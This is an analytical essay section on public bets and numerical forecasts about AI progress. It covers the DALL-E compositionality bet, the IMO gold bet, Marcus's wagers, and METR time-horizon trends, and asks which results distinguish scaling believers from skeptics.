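A skeptic who cites a failure also needs evidence about its cause. After GPT-4's release, Marcus pointed to its mistakes about the third word or letter of a sentence and said he couldn't imagine how to align a system that "cannot understand the word 'third'". A commenter on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* replied that GPT-4 could correctly name the third digit of the third three-digit prime. So it probably understood "third" but had trouble with letters and words because it receives text as tokens. Another commenter posted a conversation in which GPT-4 named the wrong word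 as the third, and admitted not noticing the error.

Alexander gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. One child is a tiny sample, and on 15 questions the gap is about a question and a half. Still, the child's result weakens the argument that such mistakes show a missing faculty, because five-year-olds presumably have the faculty and are worse than adults at using it.

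Most importantly, the failures have to last. One commenter argued that if a class of problems will stay hard for language models, somebody should be able to build a benchmark that successive models keep failing. A skeptic could define a class of questions narrowly enough for other people to write new ones, then predict that the error rate on those new questions will stay above some value however much compute developers add. Marcus's six categories are too broad for this, since GPT-3 could already answer many questions in them. Another commenter defended the open-ended search for failures, arguing that nobody has an exact definition of human flexibility. As long as critics keep finding important gaps, it is fair to say that a model isn't yet generally intelligent, but this doesn't show that scaling can't close the gaps.

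Alexander, Marcus's main opponent in this exchange, gave a 66 percent chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps doing better than a ten-year-old. He was 90 percent confident that the first widely accepted AGI would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, but only 40 percent confident that it would need no further paradigm shift beyond basics such as sensors and a longer memory for text. He therefore thought that scale alone would probably not be enough.

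### The image bet

The bet Alexander did make was about DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022. It could draw everything a prompt mentioned but often combined the parts wrongly, for instance by putting the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. The ability to combine parts in the right relations is called compositionality. Alexander expected such problems to go away "with a few months of future research". A commenter named Vitor replied that the errors came from the lack of a world model, and that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI.

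They agreed on five prompts:

1. Stained glass of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
2. An oil painting in which a man in a factory looks at a cat wearing a top hat
3. Digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
4. A 3D render in which an astronaut in space holds a fox wearing lipstick
5. Pixel art in which a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball

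On June 1, 2025, Alexander and his opponent would give each prompt ten tries on the best available model, which Alexander would choose. He would win if, for at least three of the prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The loser would pay $100, and Gwern would settle any disagreement. Because some models refused to draw people, they agreed that robots could stand in for humans.

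In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had met the bet's terms with its pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to grade AI output, had ten of its raters judge the pictures. Nine approved the best cat picture. They split five to five on the llama, because the object near its tail looked more like a globe than a bell. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer, and most of the balls looked orange. In a separate comparison, the raters slightly preferred DALL-E 2's attempts at that prompt to Imagen's. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited for newer models.

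The table follows the scores in Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

| Date | Model | Prompts met | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Edwin Chen of Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander, unofficially |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

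Forecasters had expected Alexander to win sooner. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), they gave a model a 90 percent chance of satisfying Chen by the end of 2023. Prediction market users put the chance at 62 percent, and some were furious when Chen granted only two prompts. To forecast the result well, both groups had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how fast image models would improve.

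GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try, though whether the basketball counted as red was a matter of judgment. Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

### What the win settled

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet on its terms but disputed his post's implication that AI had "mastered" image compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar material. Marcus had stayed out of the bet because he thought developers could fix any known problem without finding a general solution. Within an hour he found half a dozen prompts that GPT-4o failed. One was for a picture of a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. In GPT-4o's first picture,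 the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

Marcus is right about the terms, which didn't even require a model to be reliable on the five prompts. A model with a 6.7 percent chance of getting each image right has a 50 percent chance of producing at least one correct image in ten tries, and therefore an even chance of passing on at least three of the five prompts. The bet therefore tested whether a model had the ability at all. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, because a model that drew each prompt correctly half the time would get all five right on the first try only 3 percent of the time.

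Marcus's counterexamples also differ from the original failures. DALL-E 2 gave the lipstick to the wrong character, whereas GPT-4o gave the extra heads to the right animal but got the number wrong. This looks more like a bias toward the usual number of arms and wheels than an inability to tell which part belongs to which thing. He also found GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2 and reported that it correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. Alexander admitted that GPT-4o still couldn't handle a prompt that combined the fox, the lipstick, the basketball, the raven, the key and a newspaper headline.

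Neither original prediction was very accurate. Vitor had thought a true solution would require something close to general AI, which GPT-4o was not. Alexander had expected to wait a few months, but by his own scoring no model met the terms until 30 months later.

Marcus ended by predicting that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The prediction needs a definition of "easy", which could be what he managed himself: six failures in under an hour. If he and Alexander agreed on that and on who checks the pictures, the prediction would be a better test than the first bet, because nobody could train on the prompts.

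### Olympiad gold

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to turn their disagreement over whether AI progress would be smooth or sudden into a bet, but they eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual six-problem contest for high-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave 16 percent. Christiano gave only a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

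Unusually, Christiano also wrote down how he would react to each result. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, while no gold would earn Christiano about an eighth of a bit. Gold might also raise Christiano's probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, which doubles the odds, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. But he warned that the result would mostly test his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and would be weak evidence about whether progress is generally smooth.

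On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that its model had reached gold-medal standard at the IMO, according to a comment on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. A prediction market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it. Yudkowsky had still thought gold unlikely. One commenter had given it a 30 percent chance in advance, which would have earned almost another bit of credit over Yudkowsky.

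The result was weaker evidence of mathematical ability than the medal suggests. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes this case using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The contest usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one, which was among the three hardest since 2000. The AI systems failed to solve it and won gold on the easy and medium problems. Only one other contest since 2000 had been as accessible. Christiano had foreseen this possibility. He thought an AI was twice as likely to win gold as to solve the hardest problem, partly because it would have four chances at an easy year. A year later, several systems got full marks, which showed the ability to solve hard problems that the 2025 result had left in doubt.

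### Bets on benchmarks and exams

In April 2022 two AI researchers, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered up to $1,000 against the view that dangerous AI might be only three to seven years away. They listed seven milestones:

- over 80 percent on every subject in MMLU
- over 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
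- over 80 percent on the hardest programming problems in a benchmark called APPS
- gold at the Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run that used over 10^30 operations or $1 billion of hardware
- a robot that could reliably load and unload a dishwasher
- a self-driving Tesla that made less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They offered to bet, at even odds, that no more than one of these would happen by January 1, 2026. They wanted three-to-one odds in their favor for 2030. Two people accepted.

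Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both before the deadline, because each was convinced he would lose. Barnett later thought it had been a bad bet even for someone who expected AGI to take decades. Random guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU, so a score of 80 percent did not indicate great skill, and the existing trend already pointed to scores above 90 percent within a few years. Three years after the offer, the mathematics and benchmark milestones had all been met, but those for the dishwashing robot and the Tesla had not.

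Readers complained that the odds didn't match the claim. The post that prompted the offer put the probability of dangerous AI at a little over 30 percent. Someone who believed that could reasonably refuse an even bet on the milestones by 2026, and would need to be at least 75 percent sure of them to take the 2030 bet. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI was possibly imminent should have considered them much more likely. Others pointed out that money won after a catastrophe is worthless. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky had avoided this problem in an earlier bet on the end of the world. Caplan paid in advance, and Yudkowsky would pay him back with a premium if the world survived.

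Caplan also bet Barnett that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of his economics exams by early 2029. ChatGPT had just gotten a D on Caplan's labor economics midterm. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm. One A was not enough to settle the bet, but it made Caplan's position look weak with almost six years left.

### Marcus's offers to Musk and Brundage

In 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes how others raised the stake to $500,000. Musk would have won if AI could do three of five things: explain a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into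 a form a computer can check. Musk never replied. He might have won, since forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* page put the chance that AI would do at least three of these before 2030 at 96 percent.

In December 2024, Marcus found someone to bet against, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, they set out ten tasks, including four from the Musk list but not the kitchen task. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. If he does, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both promised to donate their stakes whatever the outcome, so the bet only decides who picks the charities. The judges may allow about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task.

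| Task | What the judges have to settle |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | How to test whether a model knows when to laugh |
| Answer questions about a new novel | How many errors "reliably" allows |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Whether they are as good as those in the *New York Times*, with nothing made up |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Whether success in small puzzle games carries over to commercial ones |
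| Write persuasive legal briefs | Who decides what is persuasive |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | How to show that no bug remains |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | How good is good enough, and how much human help counts as "little" |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | The same |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Whether a discovery is "paradigm-shifting" before other scientists have had years to use it |
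| Translate proofs into checkable form | Little, since the test is 20 out of 20 papers |

In late 2026 the bet is still open. The evidence is clearest for the video game task, where GPT-6 Astra's success with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is close to what the task requires. Models have also produced groundbreaking mathematics, which could count toward the task about discoveries, though the judges would have to decide whether any of it changed a field and how much people had helped. Even if Brundage wins all six tasks that an ordinary adult or a trained professional could do, he needs two of the other four. The most likely two are the proofs and the discoveries, because the others depend on literary taste. Metaculus forecasters gave him a 17 percent chance in January 2025, well before these results.

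### What the bets measured

| Bet | What it measured | What the parties disagreed about |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander and Vitor | One correct picture in ten, on three of five prompts | Whether image models could represent how things in a scene relate |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky | Gold in any of four contests | Whether abilities grow smoothly or in jumps |
| Barnett, Besiroglu and two opponents | Two of seven milestones | Whether dangerous AI could arrive within seven years |
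| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Whether AI will be general by the end of 2027 |

The two columns match most closely in the last row, because Marcus and Brundage agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. In the Olympiad bet, the columns have little to do with each other. After the result, one commenter on Christiano's post admitted to having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". Barnett could lose his bet and keep his main belief, that there is a huge gap between good benchmark scores and a transformed economy. None of the four bets limited how developers could improve their systems, so a win for the optimist doesn't show that scale was responsible.

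Most of the disputes were over wording that had seemed clear to the parties when they wrote it. "Correct in every particular" led to arguments over whether a ball was red and whether a bell hung from a tail or a rump. Surge AI's raters noticed that the cat prompt was unclear about who is wearing the top hat. Yudkowsky had referred to a capability existing "by the end of 2025", while Christiano had referred to an AI built before the contest, and the rules of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had to address the difference. Christiano's definition of the hardest problem was several lines long, but commenters still found past contests in which the problem that fit it would have been easy for a machine. Marcus and Brundage had to narrow the task about proofs after a mathematician objected to it. They also had to add a note warning readers not to infer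 Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

A more recent bet avoids many of these quarrels by using an official statistic. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if inflation-adjusted American output per person grows by at least 15 percent within one year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, so they break even at a probability of 20 percent. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't decide the bet. Developers can't train a model on the test, and nobody has to judge a picture. But MacAskill's side could lose even if AI became very capable, because businesses might be slow to adopt it, so the bet is a much better measure of AI's economic effects than of its intelligence.

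## Numerical forecasts and how they scored

A numerical forecast can be off by a little or a lot, whereas a bet is either won or lost. To score a forecast, we have to ask whether the quantity followed the predicted trend, whether it reached the predicted level on time, and whether someone on the other side of the scaling debate would have predicted anything different. If a skeptic expected the same numbers, a forecast that gets both the trend and the date right gives that skeptic no reason to reconsider.

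### Finnveden's curves

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden forecast how models larger than GPT-3 would score on existing benchmarks. OpenAI had published results for eight models of different sizes, and Finnveden used them as follows:

1. Group the benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension.
2. Rescale each score so that random guessing counts as 0 and the best achievable score as 1. On a four-choice test with a ceiling of 100 percent, a score of 70 percent becomes (70 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.6.
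3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the rescaled scores against the logarithm of each model's loss.
4. Use Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law to estimate the parameters, data and compute that each level of loss requires.

Finnveden plotted scores against loss instead of model size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text, which gave the small ones an advantage for their size.

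Fitting the curve is the weakest step. With noisy data, nobody can tell where an S-curve will bend until many points lie beyond the bend, and GPT-3's results stopped too early for that. Finnveden guessed that the curves were more likely to be too low than too high. By these curves, scores near the maximum would take at least a thousand times more compute, which would cost about $1 billion, and would probably take 100,000 to a million times more.

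PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, provided the first check in 2022. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* reports that PaLM's average score was on the trend. The model beat the trend on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and fell short on factual questions, pronouns and completing passages. Finnveden put little weight on the average because it combined the categories in an arbitrary way. Two years of better algorithms should also have lifted PaLM above the trend, so only matching it was slightly disappointing.

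A third post in Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* series (2023) added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. PaLM-2 was close to the trend if a leaked report of its size was right. OpenAI had published comparable GPT-4 scores for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-4's score | Compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (unrelated to Chollet's ARC) | Grade-school science questions | 96.3% | Above |
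| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible ending | 95.3% | On trend |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 87.5% | Below |
| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | 80.9 | Below |

GPT-4's average was again on trend, but this was no longer a clean test of the 2020 forecast. Finnveden had replaced Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law with the Chinchilla law, which predicts faster progress, and had refitted the curves to include an earlier model, PaLM. He published both changes after GPT-4's release. The earlier check against PaLM is better evidence because it used curves fitted only to GPT-3's results.

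*Predictions for GPT-N*, a post by another author, also from 2020, drew a different conclusion from the same eight models. It sorted the benchmarks by eye and by simple fits, and concluded that about half the tested skills, including the one tested by HellaSwag, would probably not improve much with size. GPT-3 had scored 79 percent on HellaSwag. GPT-4 later scored 95.3 percent, making about three quarters fewer errors. The post had warned that eight measurements were too few for confidence. A commenter also pointed out that accuracy always levels off near 100 percent, so a flattening curve may only mean that the model has few questions left to get wrong.

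### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

OpenAI had much better data for forecasting GPT-4 than outsiders did. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's researchers fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to the losses of smaller models trained the same way, where C is compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. Those models used as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at partial results, the researchers very accurately predicted its final loss on the company's own code.

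They also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, using models with up to a thousandth of its compute. The formula was

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^−k

For example, if the left side is 3 for a small model and halves with every tenfold increase in compute, the typical pass rate starts at e^−3, or 5 percent, and rises to 22, 47 and 69 percent over the next three tenfold increases. The forecasters are therefore extrapolating a steady trend, even though the pass rate rises quickly.

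OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its forecast of GPT-4's performance was very accurate for the group it published and almost as good for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI says it registered the predictions before training ended, but it published them only with the results, so outsiders have to take its word for this.

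The forecast is strong evidence that some abilities improve predictably. It is weaker evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis, because the method works only on problems that every model in the fit can solve at least once in a large number of tries. It can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that no smaller model could. On another test, models must judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Scores on that test had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast that extended it would have been badly wrong.

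### Epoch AI's back-tests

In a back-test, researchers set aside the results of the largest models, fit a curve to the rest and check how well it predicts the results they set aside. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) did this with 36 models that spanned five orders of magnitude of compute. When the curve was extrapolated tenfold beyond the compute of the models used to fit it, the average error on overall benchmark scores was 6 percentage points.

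A forecast with an error of 6 points is useful but not very precise. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 percent on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86.4, so the error is more than a third of the difference between them. Forecasts for individual tasks varied more: over half had errors below 10 percent, but some were far off, especially on multiple-choice tasks. The method also needs models that have already made some progress on the test, since a steep rise is hard to predict from scores near random guessing.

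Epoch AI predicted that models would pass human-level performance on BIG-Bench at about 6 × 10^25 operations of training compute, with a 90 percent chance of doing so by 5 × 10^26. The forecast links a level of performance to an amount of compute, as a test of the strong hypothesis should. But outsiders can only estimate how much compute was used to train most recent models.

### Tournaments and surveys

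People who forecast without a formula did worse. In mid-2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind for superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier contests. Planned Obsolescence compares their forecasts with the actual results.

| Test | Best score when they forecast | Expected by June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
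| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

On MATH, the score rose about seven times as much as expected, and the superforecasters had considered a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than they did. His forecasts improved the following year. The next MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the next MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle of the range he considered likely.

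MATH's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and wrote that if this continued, "we will need algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale". The jump to 50 percent didn't refute them, because Google's Minerva, the model that achieved it, combined great size with new methods. Google had trained a large language model further on mathematical text and chosen the most common of many sampled answers. The superforecasters were wrong about how fast accuracy would rise, but we can't tell from this result whether MATH's creators were wrong about what it would take.

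Surveys show a similar pattern. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning experts in 2016 when AI would reach various milestones. They were reasonably well calibrated overall, but games and robotics advanced more slowly than they expected, and language and programming advanced faster. When she asked again in mid-2022, the experts expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay or answer factual questions better than an expert with a search engine. Planned Obsolescence judged that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did these things within months.

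The Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with superforecasters in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Steinhardt thought the machine learning experts forecast MATH and MMLU results reasonably well, while the superforecasters again underestimated progress. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only $100 million to $180 million. The experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters. Deferring to people with good general records probably made the forecast worse here. Planned Obsolescence predicted a run costing over $1 billion by 2025.

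These results count against people who expected slow progress, but not necessarily against skeptics of scaling, because most of the participants had not said what they thought caused progress.

### Gwern and Kokotajlo

Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) made predictions for the next two years, and Gwern later marked many of them in brackets as right, wrong or undecided. A third party also reviewed the list in October 2024.

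Gwern says the most important error was expecting large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT's success later that year made them rush to do so. Two technical predictions also remain unconfirmed. Gwern expected the largest vision models to stop being fooled by images that researchers had subtly altered, but researchers mostly dropped the question. Gwern also expected models to learn continually while in use, which research supports but developers don't yet rely on. Gwern correctly predicted that video would be the next kind of content models learned to generate, and that someone would eventually do the same for music.

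Gwern's list gives no probabilities, and several entries have no measure of success. One of these is the prediction of "no major progress in self-driving cars", and Gwern has not said whether it came true. By 2024 Waymo was selling driverless rides in San Francisco, which some people would call major progress and others a slow expansion of an old project.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) is a year-by-year story about the future. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from the story's first three years.

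| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The published table gives 8 and 6 for the last two totals, but its rows add up to 9 and 7.) The share of forecasts that were fully right fell from 78 percent in the first year to 44 percent in the third, as expected for forecasts made further ahead. One of the best forecasts was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations. The worst was that public excitement would fade in 2024 as the number of chatbot users grew more slowly. The grader thought the story was about right on the pace of progress but too pessimistic about abilities.

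The grades are rough because one person assigned them in about an hour, mostly by intuition. But the grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already widely known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to support it. This is good practice because otherwise a forecaster can build a good record by predicting the obvious.

### METR's time horizon

Models now approach the maximum score on benchmarks so quickly that no single benchmark can track progress for long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposes a common scale. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

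METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 230 tasks, which each model typically attempts eight times. Researchers then fit a curve to the passes and failures. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These two figures imply a β of about 0.8. The same curve would give GPT-5 a 27 percent chance on an eight-hour task, and a 99 percent horizon of only half a minute. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

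METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure the horizon are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear success criteria, and need little background knowledge. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do any two-hour job. Nor is the horizon the length of time a model can work alone. Models do worse when a person judges the whole result. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that had passed the automatic tests.

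Time horizons have grown from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The original analysis found that they doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a similar doubling time for the whole period, 196.5 days, but a shorter one, 130.8 days, for models released since 2023.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the times humans took to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. Individual horizons were much less certain, since a consistent error in the human times could plausibly make them 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affects all models equally doesn't change the trend. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

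Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The trend did not slow when models passed 30 minutes, even though further gains were harder, so by Fithian's measure the underlying progress probably sped up.

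### Forecasts that came too early or too late

Some believers expected the horizon to grow faster than it did in 2025. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen fairly good arguments that models might reach eight hours by that August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. At the 135-day doubling time Greenblatt calculated for 2025, growing by the remaining factor of 3.5 would take eight more months. Six months after GPT-5, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours, if we accept its central estimate.

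The scenario AI 2027 also predicted faster progress than occurred. One commenter on tdo's post noted that the scenario's curve put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's. Another pointed out that it predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench by the end of August, when the best score was about 75. The first commenter took the gap in horizons as strong evidence against the scenario's assumption of faster-than-exponential growth. The gap was strong evidence against the scenario's dates, but a curve of the same shape that started later could have fit the same data.

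By November 2026, the AI 2027 scenario looked slow by one measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Mowshowitz judged this several months ahead of AI 2027. The comparison is rough, because a speed-up in research and a score on software tasks are different quantities.

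Ajeya Cotra of METR underestimated progress, whereas Greenblatt had overestimated it. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded in March that this was much too low, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and made a new guess of over 100 hours.

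Much of the error came from the choice of which trend to extend. A time horizon of five hours in late November 2025 would grow to about 21 hours by the end of 2026 at the long-run doubling time, but to about 42 at the rate since 2023. Both exponential trends were fitted to the same data, and Cotra had stayed close to the slower one. However, the 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the February estimate alone was compatible with almost no improvement. Cotra relied partly on other evidence, such as agents that had written a working compiler.

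The scale itself then became less reliable. Only 19 of the tasks behind the February estimate would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra also doubts that very long tasks are a distinct level of difficulty, because a month's work on software can often be divided into shorter jobs for several people.

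In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *METR Time Horizons* had forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a larger share of spending. The November results are early evidence against that forecast, which also covers 2027.

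METR's trend also implied that models would handle month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. If a month is 167 working hours, the 12-hour time horizon of February 2026 would grow to a month in mid-2027 at the faster doubling time and in early 2028 at the slower one. The forecast therefore still looks reasonable, though the month-long tasks needed to check it may be hard to build.

### Marcus's predictions for 2024

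Marcus makes yearly predictions, and claimed to have gotten all seven right for 2024. They were:

- seven to ten models at GPT-4's level
- no massive advance, with either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one
- price wars
- little lasting advantage for any company
- no robust solution to hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact)
- only modest lasting adoption by businesses
- modest profits, split among seven to ten companies

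At Marcus's request, a critic reviewed the list by reversing each prediction and asking which version better matched the year's events. This method helps catch vague wording, but it doesn't measure how hard the predictions were to get right.

Four of Marcus's seven forecasts concern business. A believer could have expected price wars and thin profits too, since both are likely if several companies learn to scale at once. Hallucinations remained a problem, but few believers' arguments depended on their disappearing within a year. His forecast of no massive advance bears most on scaling. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, so Marcus was right about the product. But in December 2024 OpenAI announced o3's ARC results, which Chollet, also a skeptic, called a breakthrough. Marcus can fairly claim that pretraining alone produced no leap that year, but it's harder for him to claim there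 was no leap at all, because he hadn't said how large an advance would have to be to count as massive.

### Which forecasts could tell the two sides apart

| Forecast | Trend | Date | Who would have predicted something different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden's curves | Right on average | None given | People who expected benchmark scores to level off |
| OpenAI's for GPT-4 | Right, except on the easiest problems | None needed | Few people, since smaller models could already solve the problems |
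| Superforecasters on MATH | Much too slow | Much too late | People who expected fast progress from any cause |
| AI 2027 on software tasks | Right direction, too fast in 2025 | Too early | People who expected slower progress from any cause |
| Cotra's for 2026 | Right direction, too slow | Too late | People who expected the recent, faster trend to continue |
| Marcus's for 2024 | Right for GPT-5, doubtful for o3 | Right for GPT-5 | People who expected a great leap within the year |

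Finnveden's forecast was the best test of scaling in this group, because it tied scores to loss and compute and because someone had published a competing forecast that scores would plateau. But Finnveden didn't think high scores on those benchmarks would be much direct evidence that a model could make long-term plans or have new scientific ideas, so Chollet or LeCun could have accepted every curve without giving up their skepticism.

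METR plots ability against date, so its trend can't show whether scale caused the gains. The trend is still evidence against the view that models would stall on longer tasks, and that evidence strengthens as the trend continues.

The two sides may disagree more about tasks that need judgment. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. His remark came after the results, so it was not a forecast, but he and the believers could each publish a forecast now of how many of the next hundred evaluations that models design will be good enough for METR to use.

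## Whether the gains came from scale

METR's time horizon kept rising while developers changed both the size of their models and how they build them. Since 2024 they have made models larger and added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, tools, and better data and algorithms, often several in one release. When such a model succeeds, a believer can credit its compute and a skeptic can credit the new methods.

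Whether an improvement counts as scaling depends on the definition. Under the weak hypothesis, only lower loss from more compute and data counts, while under the strong one, the abilities that lower loss brings count. By scaling, skeptics usually mean a bigger pretraining run with the same method.

| Source of improvement | What it is | Weak | Strong | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | More parameters and training text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
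| Better algorithms | Changes in design or training that get the same result from less compute | No | Only through lower loss | No |
| Curated and synthetic data | Selecting better text, or having models write it | Only the added quantity | Only through lower loss | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewarding a model for answers that pass a check | No | Disputed | No |
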